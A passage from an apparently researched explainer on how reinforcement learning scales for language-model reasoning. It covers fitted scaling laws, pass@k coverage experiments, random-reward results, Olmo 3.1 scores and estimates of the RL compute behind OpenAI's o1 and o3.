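C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line passes through the starting score, and B_lin is the gain per unit of log compute. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so the predicted score has no upper limit. Shen and colleagues fitted a law of this form to their chess models, with a slope that depends on pretraining.

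The two laws are hard to tell apart over a limited range of compute. In the invented example above, a straight line through the S-curve's values at 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours stays within 0.017 of the curve between those two values. At a million GPU-hours, the line gives a pass rate of 0.695 and the curve gives 0.597.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both laws on the same runs. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

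Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well, accounting for 92 to 99% of the variation in scores on the mathematics tests and about 85 to 93% on a programming test and a planning test. Their predictions for the later steps were reliable for mathematics and for the average of the tests, but less reliable for programming and planning. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line than the mixed run, which began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated the mixed run's scores.

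The runs ended at about twice the fitted compute, so they cannot show whether either law holds at ten times that amount. Khatri and colleagues went slightly further with Scout, to 2.8 times, but they tested on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks, which are a harder test and closer to what readers of published scores would want to predict.

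The straight lines also show that RL raised scores more on some benchmarks than on others. In the mixed run, each doubling of compute added about 6.6 points on AIME 2024 but only about 1.3 on LiveCodeBench, the programming test.

The fitted ceilings are much less certain than the fits themselves. For LiveCodeBench in the mathematics run, the S-curve has a ceiling of 100% and reaches half its gain only after more than a million GPU-hours, which means the data did not determine a ceiling. On AIME 2024, the fitted ceiling is 36% for the mathematics run and 47% for the mixed run.

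Qwen3-14B-Base can learn more than either figure suggests. When Cheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on 40,000 solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, it scored 63% on AIME 2024, though it got worse at many other tasks. A fitted ceiling applies only to the particular combination of base model, problems and training method used.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why two such different laws can both fit. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL gradually shifts probability towards strategies that work. They prove that both laws approximate the resulting scores over a limited stretch of training. The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem and a fixed skill at carrying out each strategy. But it supports the point that a good fit over a short stretch is weak evidence of how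 scores will change much later in training.

In April 2026, Meta published RL curves for its model Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues describe them as log-linear gains in training scores as RL steps increase. If that is right, scores had not reached an obvious plateau in the range Meta showed, but they could still level off beyond it.

There are two further reasons for caution about Meta's curves. Scores on training problems can rise faster than scores on new ones, and later steps can take more GPU-hours than earlier ones because the answers get longer. The longer answers did not change the shape of the curve in the Qwen runs, since the logarithm of GPU-hours rose almost linearly with the logarithm of steps, but Meta's runs may have behaved differently.

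### ProRL: a long run on a small model

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) was an earlier attempt to run RL for much longer than usual, on a model with only 1.5 billion weights. According to Khatri and colleagues, it ran for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and took 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth as many as the longest ScaleRL run.

ProRL's main contribution was methods for keeping the run stable. It penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy and periodically reset that copy, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. It also controlled the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied its attempts are, because the algorithm learns little from near-identical attempts.

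The 1.5B model improved substantially and matched larger models on some benchmarks. NVIDIA's team also claims that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, which other researchers dispute. The improvement is good evidence that a small model can benefit from far more RL than developers usually gave it at the time. But ProRL doesn't include a fitted curve of performance against compute, so it doesn't show how quickly the returns fell.

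ScaleRL later ran for more than three times as many steps without any penalty for drift. Its results also cast doubt on a common explanation for stalled runs, which is that the model's attempts lose variety, or entropy. Two runs with different batch sizes lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, yet the one with larger batches did much better on outside tests. Some variety may be necessary for progress, but more of it does not guarantee a better model.

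### Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1

Among released models, the cleanest comparison of this kind is between Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which share the same base model, fine-tuning, preference tuning and first part of RL. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 Think 32B on 20 November 2025. According to the institute's announcement, it then resumed the same RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, going over the same dataset again, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B on 12 December.

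The extra RL took about 113,000 GPU-hours. The base model took about 1.04 million H100 hours, based on the durations that Ettinger and colleagues give for pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage. If the 224 GPUs used for the extra RL were also H100s, it took about 11% as much compute as the base model and cost about $226,000 at the team's assumed rate of $2 per hour.

The next table shows the institute's scores for Olmo 3.1 and for the earlier stages. Some of the earlier-stage scores come from a copy of the institute's results on the website of FriendliAI, a model-hosting company.

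| Test | Before RL | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 | Change from the extra RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | +3.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 45.2 | 50.8 | 53.4 | +2.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | +0.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 |
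| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 | −1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | +4.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | −1.0 |

RL added only 1.8 points on AIME 2025 in the original Olmo 3 release, but 7.4 points with the longer run. Because the first run stopped early, its result understated what RL could do for this base by a factor of about four.

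The largest gain was on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, where the institute reports an improvement of more than 20 points, to 68.1. The model had almost no room left to improve on MATH. Factual recall continued to fall slightly, which fits the DeepSeek results. The institute also mentions stronger coding in its announcement, but the LiveCodeBench score did not rise.

The announcement does not include answer lengths, so some of the gain may come from Olmo 3.1 writing longer answers. Two points on a curve are also too few to show whether performance was close to levelling off.

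The institute also trained the same base into a 32B Instruct model, which is meant to answer without a long chain of thought. Its model card on Hugging Face gives AIME 2025 scores of 8.2 after fine-tuning, 23.3 after preference tuning and 57.9 after RL. RL added 34.6 points, nearly five times as much as it added for Olmo 3.1 Think.

Most of the difference probably comes from training before RL. The Think model had learned from the solutions of other reasoning models. It already scored 66.2 after fine-tuning, higher than the Instruct model's final score, so RL had much less room to improve it.

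### From small open models to frontier models

Frontier models are far larger than the models in these experiments, and the evidence suggests that RL helps larger models more. Scout overtook the 8B model with far less RL compute and had a higher ceiling. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A plateau in an 8B model is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model would level off at a similar score or after a similar amount of compute.

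The tasks differ too. ScaleRL trained mostly on mathematics problems with a single checkable answer. When the team added programming problems, results in both subjects followed the predicted curves, but the curves had different shapes, with B at 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming. The team did not test multi-step tasks with tools, which now make up much of what commercial models do. Feedback on such tasks comes more slowly, as DeepSeek found with software repair, so the same number of GPU-hours allows fewer attempts to learn from.

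Progress on held-out problems also does not guarantee progress elsewhere. In ScaleRL runs with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. A lab that tracks only problems similar to its training data could conclude that RL is still improving its model when users would notice no difference.

Work on RL outside language models gives some reason to expect regular curves over wider ranges. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two game environments and predicted their performance at up to a hundred times the compute of the smaller runs. The predictions held only after they replaced the raw game score with a rating based on how often one agent beats another. In one game, the best model size shrank over part of the range as compute grew, which the smooth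 overall trend did not show. They argue that such laws need not exist for every environment.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to frontier labs is that the labs have no reason to keep their set-up fixed. Khatri and colleagues state their law for a fixed model and fixed training data. A company can write new problems when the old ones become too easy, allow longer answers or switch to a better base model, and each of these changes starts a new curve with a higher ceiling. Its scores could keep rising in a fairly straight line against log compute even if every run levels off. A straight line in a company's chart is therefore evidence of what RL alone can do only if the company also says what it held constant.

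## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities: the pass@k experiments

RL can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve problems that its base model could not, or by making it more reliable on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. A scaling curve looks the same in both cases because it shows only how often a single attempt succeeds. Researchers therefore give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and compare the results.

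### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n answers to the problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

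and average the result over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three contain only wrong answers, which gives a pass@2 of 0.5.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves A 95% of the time and never solves B, so its pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is 99.7%. The RL model's pass@256 is 50%, because it still never solves B. The base model overtakes the RL model at four attempts, with 50.8% against 50.0%.

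### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that another team had trained using only RL, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The problems ranged from school mathematics to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics with diagrams.

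The RL models led at one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming and diagram problems. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the RL model solved.

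More training widened the gap. Yue and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
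| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, the model improved much faster on its training problems than on new ones, and it lost coverage on both. Less varied output explains only part of this loss. The team raised the RL model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

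Yue and colleagues describe the base models' lead at large k as consistent, but in their own comparison of six RL algorithms, a model trained with Reinforce++ had a higher pass@256 than the base model on all three sets of problems, by 0.5 or 0.6 points. A safer summary of that comparison is that RL more than doubled pass@1 and left coverage about the same or slightly lower.

To see whether RL had produced new kinds of solution, Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of the RL model's answers under the base model. Low perplexity means that the base model gives the answer's tokens high probabilities. The RL model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the answers the base model is most likely to write itself. The team concludes that the base model could already produce these lines of reasoning.

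This evidence is thin because it comes from 16 answers by each model to each of two AIME problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a few very unlikely tokens can have little effect on it. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer have a probability of 1% each, they raise the log-perplexity by less than 0.05, but they make the whole answer 10²⁰ times less likely than if those ten tokens had been certain.

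Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from R1, and the resulting model stayed well above its base across the pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues infer that a stronger teacher can add reasoning patterns that RL does not. But R1 was itself trained with RL on a far larger base, so the comparison is partly between a small base and a large one.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

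Most mathematics tests check only the final answer, so a model given many attempts can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version and had a small reasoning model judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier experiments, but when the reasoning was also checked, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data cutoff.

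Wen and colleagues also show why a reward for the final answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26. A correctly reasoned attempt gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and a faulty one about −0.36, so RL favours correct reasoning. But RL also reinforces faulty reasoning when it happens to reach the right answer. In the team's training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, yet a substantial share of those answers contained faulty reasoning.

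The result does not hold on every test. On the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model also found correctly reasoned solutions after relatively few attempts, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. The judge may also favour the RL model, because DeepSeek trained the judge on R1-0528's output and it might mark a base model's terse solution as incomplete.

Yue and colleagues had already removed the AIME 2024 problems that a model could easily guess and checked by hand some solutions to those the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for five of six problems, and the RL model for four of six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that luck does not explain all of the base model's successes after many attempts. The programming results also suggest this, because a wrong program seldom passes every test.

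### Problems the base never solved

NVIDIA's ProRL team argued that earlier experiments had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of task. After a much longer run, the team reported that its trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Wen and colleagues note that the team also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Cheng and colleagues observe that the large gains tend to come where the base model starts with low coverage.

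A base model that fails at every k tested might still succeed with more samples. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so it is more useful to ask how probable a solution is in the base than whether it is present at all. If RL raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, users can solve problems with the trained model that they could not in practice have solved with the base.

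RL might also produce new abilities by combining skills that the base model has separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues reported this for a synthetic task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026). *Select and Improve* (2026) found a more limited effect on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each problem needed the result of the one before. RL helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise it did not help at all, even though the model could solve each problem separately. This agrees with Qu's finding that RL stalls when the base model never combines the steps into a full solution.

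The choice of training problems also matters. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes RL on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. After this training, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, RL on separate skills often did not improve accuracy on problems that combined them. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots brought no gain on problems that needed both. When a problem required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

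Pass@k can miss new combinations of skills because it counts only correct answers, not how the model reached them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution to the number puzzle Countdown as a tree of partial calculations. After RL, their models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and produced tree shapes that had not appeared in training, though they remained unreliable on some deeply nested shapes.

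### Better sampling from an untrained base

If RL mainly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results to sum to one. With a power of 4, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

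Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, and it can favour a different answer. Suppose one answer begins with "Let" and has a probability of 40%, while three others begin with "We" and have 20% each. Squaring the first-word probabilities, 40% and 60%, and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives "We" a probability of 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead gives 0.16 for the "Let" answer and 0.12 for the other three together, so the "Let" answer has a probability of 57% after rescaling.

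There are far too many possible answers to calculate all these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program picks a random point in a draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version depending on how probable the two versions are, and repeats this many times. The method needs no training or answer checker, but it uses much more computation per answer. In their experiments, it nearly matched RL on MATH500 and beat it on a programming test, and the answers stayed varied. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

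*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains from power sampling. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it brought no consistent gain, while RL more than doubled the base model's score. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from 12.2% to 22.4%. All methods were limited to 8,192 tokens, so the results might differ with a higher limit.

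The team then looked for the parts of an answer that account for the RL model's higher accuracy. The base model wrote each answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, a program inserted the RL model's token. These insertions made up about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems, they raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

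Changing a small number of tokens can change a whole answer. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base's 3,248, so the higher score again came with more inference compute. The choice of tokens also mattered, since pass@1 reached only 14.7% when the program inserted the base's own most probable token at the points of disagreement. The base could evidently write almost all of a good solution, but it needed RL to change which tokens it chose at certain points.

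### Gains from random rewards

Karan and Du's experiments included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and results on this model need particular care. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained it with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Most of that gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with the same training.

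With random rewards, right and wrong attempts are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the model cannot learn any mathematics from the rewards. Researchers disagree about why the score still rises. Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. They argue that clipping strengthens tendencies the model already has, such as Qwen2.5-Math's useful tendency to reason in program code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the output is.

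Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. When given 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test without leaked problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. But random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family, so other researchers credit the general strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

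The starting score can also be misleading. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's base models do much worse on questions in the official chat format. RL can then raise the score partly by getting the model used to that format. This may have contributed to the rise Yue and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score, from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 steps.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find skills that a base model has but seldom shows. In one experiment, the training questions were meaningless strings of tokens. The effect on an OLMo 2 model depended sharply on whether the strings came with instructions for solving a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation is that the instructions bring out behaviour the base model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

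A higher score after RL is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards. An experiment is more convincing if it includes a run with random rewards, a base model from another family, and a test newer than the base model. R1-Zero's result on CNMO 2024 meets the last condition. Leaked test problems can also distort pass@k, because the base model may produce a partly memorized answer after a few hundred attempts, making its coverage look wider than it is.

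### Coverage can rise or fall

Cheng and colleagues also measured coverage in the experiments on which they fitted their scaling laws. They drew 1,024 answers per problem from each model. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics:

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
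| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet (reasoning puzzles) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Qwen's coverage fell on two of the three mathematics tests, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, lost coverage on all three after RL on the same problems. On BoxNet, where the base model seldom succeeded, Qwen's coverage rose strongly. Gemma's coverage of BoxNet also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its pass@1 fell. GPQA coverage is a weak measure of ability at k = 1,024, because the questions are multiple choice and guessing alone would get nearly all of them right at least once in that many attempts.

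The AIME changes are too small to support a strong conclusion. Each test has 30 problems, and each change in coverage comes from two of them. On AIME 2024, the RL model failed to solve two problems that the base model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Pass@1024 depends heavily on problems that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts, so another set of samples could give a different result.

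Some individual problems give firmer evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen on mathematics and programming together. On one CodeContests problem, the base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of those programs used an efficient sorting method. Every program from the trained model exceeded the time limit. On another problem, the trained model succeeded 74 times and the base model never did. RL thus removed a working ability in one case and raised the success rate in the other by a factor of at least about 25, taking 0.29% as the upper limit for the base model's true rate.

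The team also sampled 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and had another language model group them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL on mathematics. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's answers used a binary search.

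Some of those 12.7% are strategies the base model already uses. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. A second sample of 16 base answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and only the excess over that share would be due to RL. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies alone can widen or narrow coverage at a given number of attempts, so pass@1024 can rise without RL creating any new strategies.

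### What this means for attribution

In the same data, the RL model's score with one attempt is within 1.3 points of the base model's score with four on MATH500, both AIME tests and BoxNet. On these tests, 200 steps of RL raised the score about as much as giving the base model three extra attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

Most users have no such way of picking the correct answer. Someone who asks a question once benefits from the higher pass@1, whether RL taught the model something new or made it reliable at something it used to get right only occasionally. The lost coverage matters more to someone who can generate hundreds of attempts and check them automatically, for example by running a program against tests. It also matters to a developer who plans further RL, because the algorithm cannot reinforce a solution the model no longer produces.

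Gains from RL are therefore still due to RL, whichever side of the dispute is right. Qwen3-14B started from the same base weights throughout, so RL caused its rise from 15.7% to 33.5% on AIME 2024. The size of that rise probably depended on the base model too, since Qwen and Llama gained different amounts from the same RL on Countdown.

Pass@k could help show whether a new model's gain comes from a better base or from more RL, but only to someone who can sample from both the base and the finished model. The experiments so far are also limited to models with at most 32 billion weights and mostly to mathematics and programming tasks, and many of the RL runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Currently, only the developer of a frontier model can measure how far RL widens or narrows its coverage.

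## OpenAI's o1 and o3: ten times the training, and longer answers

OpenAI drew attention to the question of what RL contributes when it released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that performance improved steadily with more RL and with more time spent on each question. Seven months later, OpenAI released o3 and said it had increased both about tenfold. It did not say which base model either model started from, so outsiders have had to rely on charts without numbers, a few sentences in a paper, and the price list.

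### The curves and the tenfold statement

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME problems with one attempt per problem. One plots accuracy against the compute used for training and the other against the compute used for answering. In both, the points rise along a fairly straight line. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such charts make the trend look better than it is, because the logarithmic scale hides how fast the compute rises.

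OpenAI first showed o3 in December 2024. It solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the best earlier models solved about 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to larger-scale RL.

When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. OpenAI didn't say there which model it was comparing o3 with, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, takes this to mean ten times o1's RL compute. A chart from the o3 launch video supports this interpretation. It plots the AIME scores of successive versions of o1 and o3 against training compute, and the final o3 has ten times the compute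 of the final o1.

The presenters did not explain what the chart's axis measures. Epoch AI infers that it is RL compute alone, because the earliest o1 version on the chart, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, already scores about 25% on AIME. A model with that little total training, including pretraining, would solve almost no AIME problems.

RL and answer length therefore changed together, as they did in R1-0528. OpenAI offers one comparison that partly separates them, saying that o3 performs better than o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost. This suggests that longer answers don't account for the whole gain, though o3's answers could still have been longer at the same cost. OpenAI's *o1* page lists a price of $60 per million output tokens, and PromptHub's *o3 overview* gives o3's launch price as $40, so the same money bought 1.5 times as many tokens from o3.

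### How the models scored

OpenAI chose to compare o1 with GPT-4o, its standard chat model at the time. The o3 column comes mainly from RankedAGI's *o3* page, which collects published results. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 or 87.7 |
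| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1 | not given | 78.2 | 82.9 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 | not given |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,706 |

Published lists give different scores for o3 on GPQA Diamond, so its gain over o1 is either 6 or about 10 points. RankedAGI lists the higher score.

From o1-preview to o1, the mathematics score rose by almost 30 points, while the science score rose by 4 and the knowledge score fell slightly. DeepSeek's models showed much the same pattern when the RL changed but the base model did not. With a majority vote over 64 answers, o1-preview and o1 score about the same on GPQA Diamond, at 78.3% and 78.0%. On that test, the extra training seems to have made single answers more reliable without improving the majority answer.

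Sampling many answers per problem could also raise o1's mathematics score without training o1 further. On AIME 2024, o1 reached 83% by a vote over 64 answers and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. With a single answer per problem, o3 does almost as well as o1 did with 1,000, though each o3 answer may be much longer than one of o1's.

The programming results are harder to interpret, because OpenAI changed how it selected answers as well as how it trained the model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 with additional RL on programming problems. The additional RL raised the Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests then raised it to 2,092, and a full procedure for choosing among many attempts raised it to 2,214. Selection therefore added 407 points, about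 three times the 134 points from the additional RL.

An early version of o3 reached a rating of 2,724. The paper credits this to further RL and stresses that o3 needs no selection strategy designed by people. But its appendix says that a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 attempts at each problem, and that o3 could submit up to ten. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 attempts were correct. Ten random submissions would have had a 5% chance of including a correct one, yet o3's first submission was correct. The appendix lists 11 solved problems on which ten random submissions would have succeeded less than half the time. The ranking therefore probably accounts for some of the early o3's 1,051-point lead over o1, but the paper gives no rating for o3 without it.

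On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, the paper reports gains of 8.1 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, 8.6 from o1-preview to o1, and 22.8 from o1 to o3. The surrounding software complicates these comparisons, because OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files and gave it a different set-up.

### Did o3 start from o1's base?

The programming paper comes closest to an answer. It calls o3 a model "even further trained with RL" and says that "further RL training" explains its lead over o1 and o1-ioi. Read literally, this means that OpenAI continued training o1's base, or even o1 itself, but it could also mean only that o3 had more RL in total, on whatever base. The paper says explicitly that the team resumed RL from the o1 checkpoint to train o1-ioi, but it doesn't say this about o3. McAleese's explanation also leaves the base unclear, since a model can owe most of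 its improvement to RL and still have a new base.

*What is o3's base model?*, an online discussion from early 2025, opens by citing knowledge cutoffs as strong evidence that o3 was built on GPT-4o, because the smaller o3-mini had the same late-2023 cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. One participant objected that OpenAI might have distilled o3-mini into an older small model, and added that a later cutoff for the full o3 would be convincing evidence that it was not built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's developer pages now list a cutoff of 1 October 2023 for o1 and 1 June 2024 for o3.

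Further training can move an old base's cutoff, so o3 could share o1's base even though it fails that participant's test for a shared base. The programming paper suggests that the cutoff moved while OpenAI was developing o3. The early version's training data ended before the first test contest, which was held on 23 December 2023, so its cutoff is compatible with o1's. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the team used a later version of o3 with "fresher training data". OpenAI may have trained the same base further, switched to a newer base, or added the new material only in post-training.

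Price is a clue to a model's size, because generating a token costs more when the network uses more weights. At launch, o3 cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, two thirds of o1's $15 and $60. That is some evidence against a much larger base, but it doesn't show whether o3 uses o1's base or a new one of similar size. Price also depends on software, chips and OpenAI's margin. OpenAI later cut o3's input price fivefold, to $2, without renaming the model or announcing a change to it.

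OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed which base model o3 used. The launch post and the programming paper don't name one, and the text of OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a later post about its base models, mentions neither o1 nor o3. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o a plausible base for o3, but also thinks it "very possible" that OpenAI used GPT-4.1, a newer model. The clues support the idea that an early version of o3 used o1's base somewhat better than the idea that the released o3 used exactly the same base weights as o1.

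### How much compute the RL took

OpenAI gave only a ratio between o1 and o3, so Epoch AI looked for absolute amounts in other companies' models soon after o3's release. It measured compute in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations:

| Model | Estimated RL compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
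| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |

The Phi-4 estimate, for example, starts from Microsoft's 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, that makes 460 million tokens. Multiplying by the model's 14 billion weights and by 6, the usual number of operations per weight per token in training, gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

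Epoch AI's estimate for R1 turned out too high. It put the cost at about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's own figure, and the generated text at about 2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero could have generated at most about 350 billion tokens, even if every attempt had reached the final length limit.

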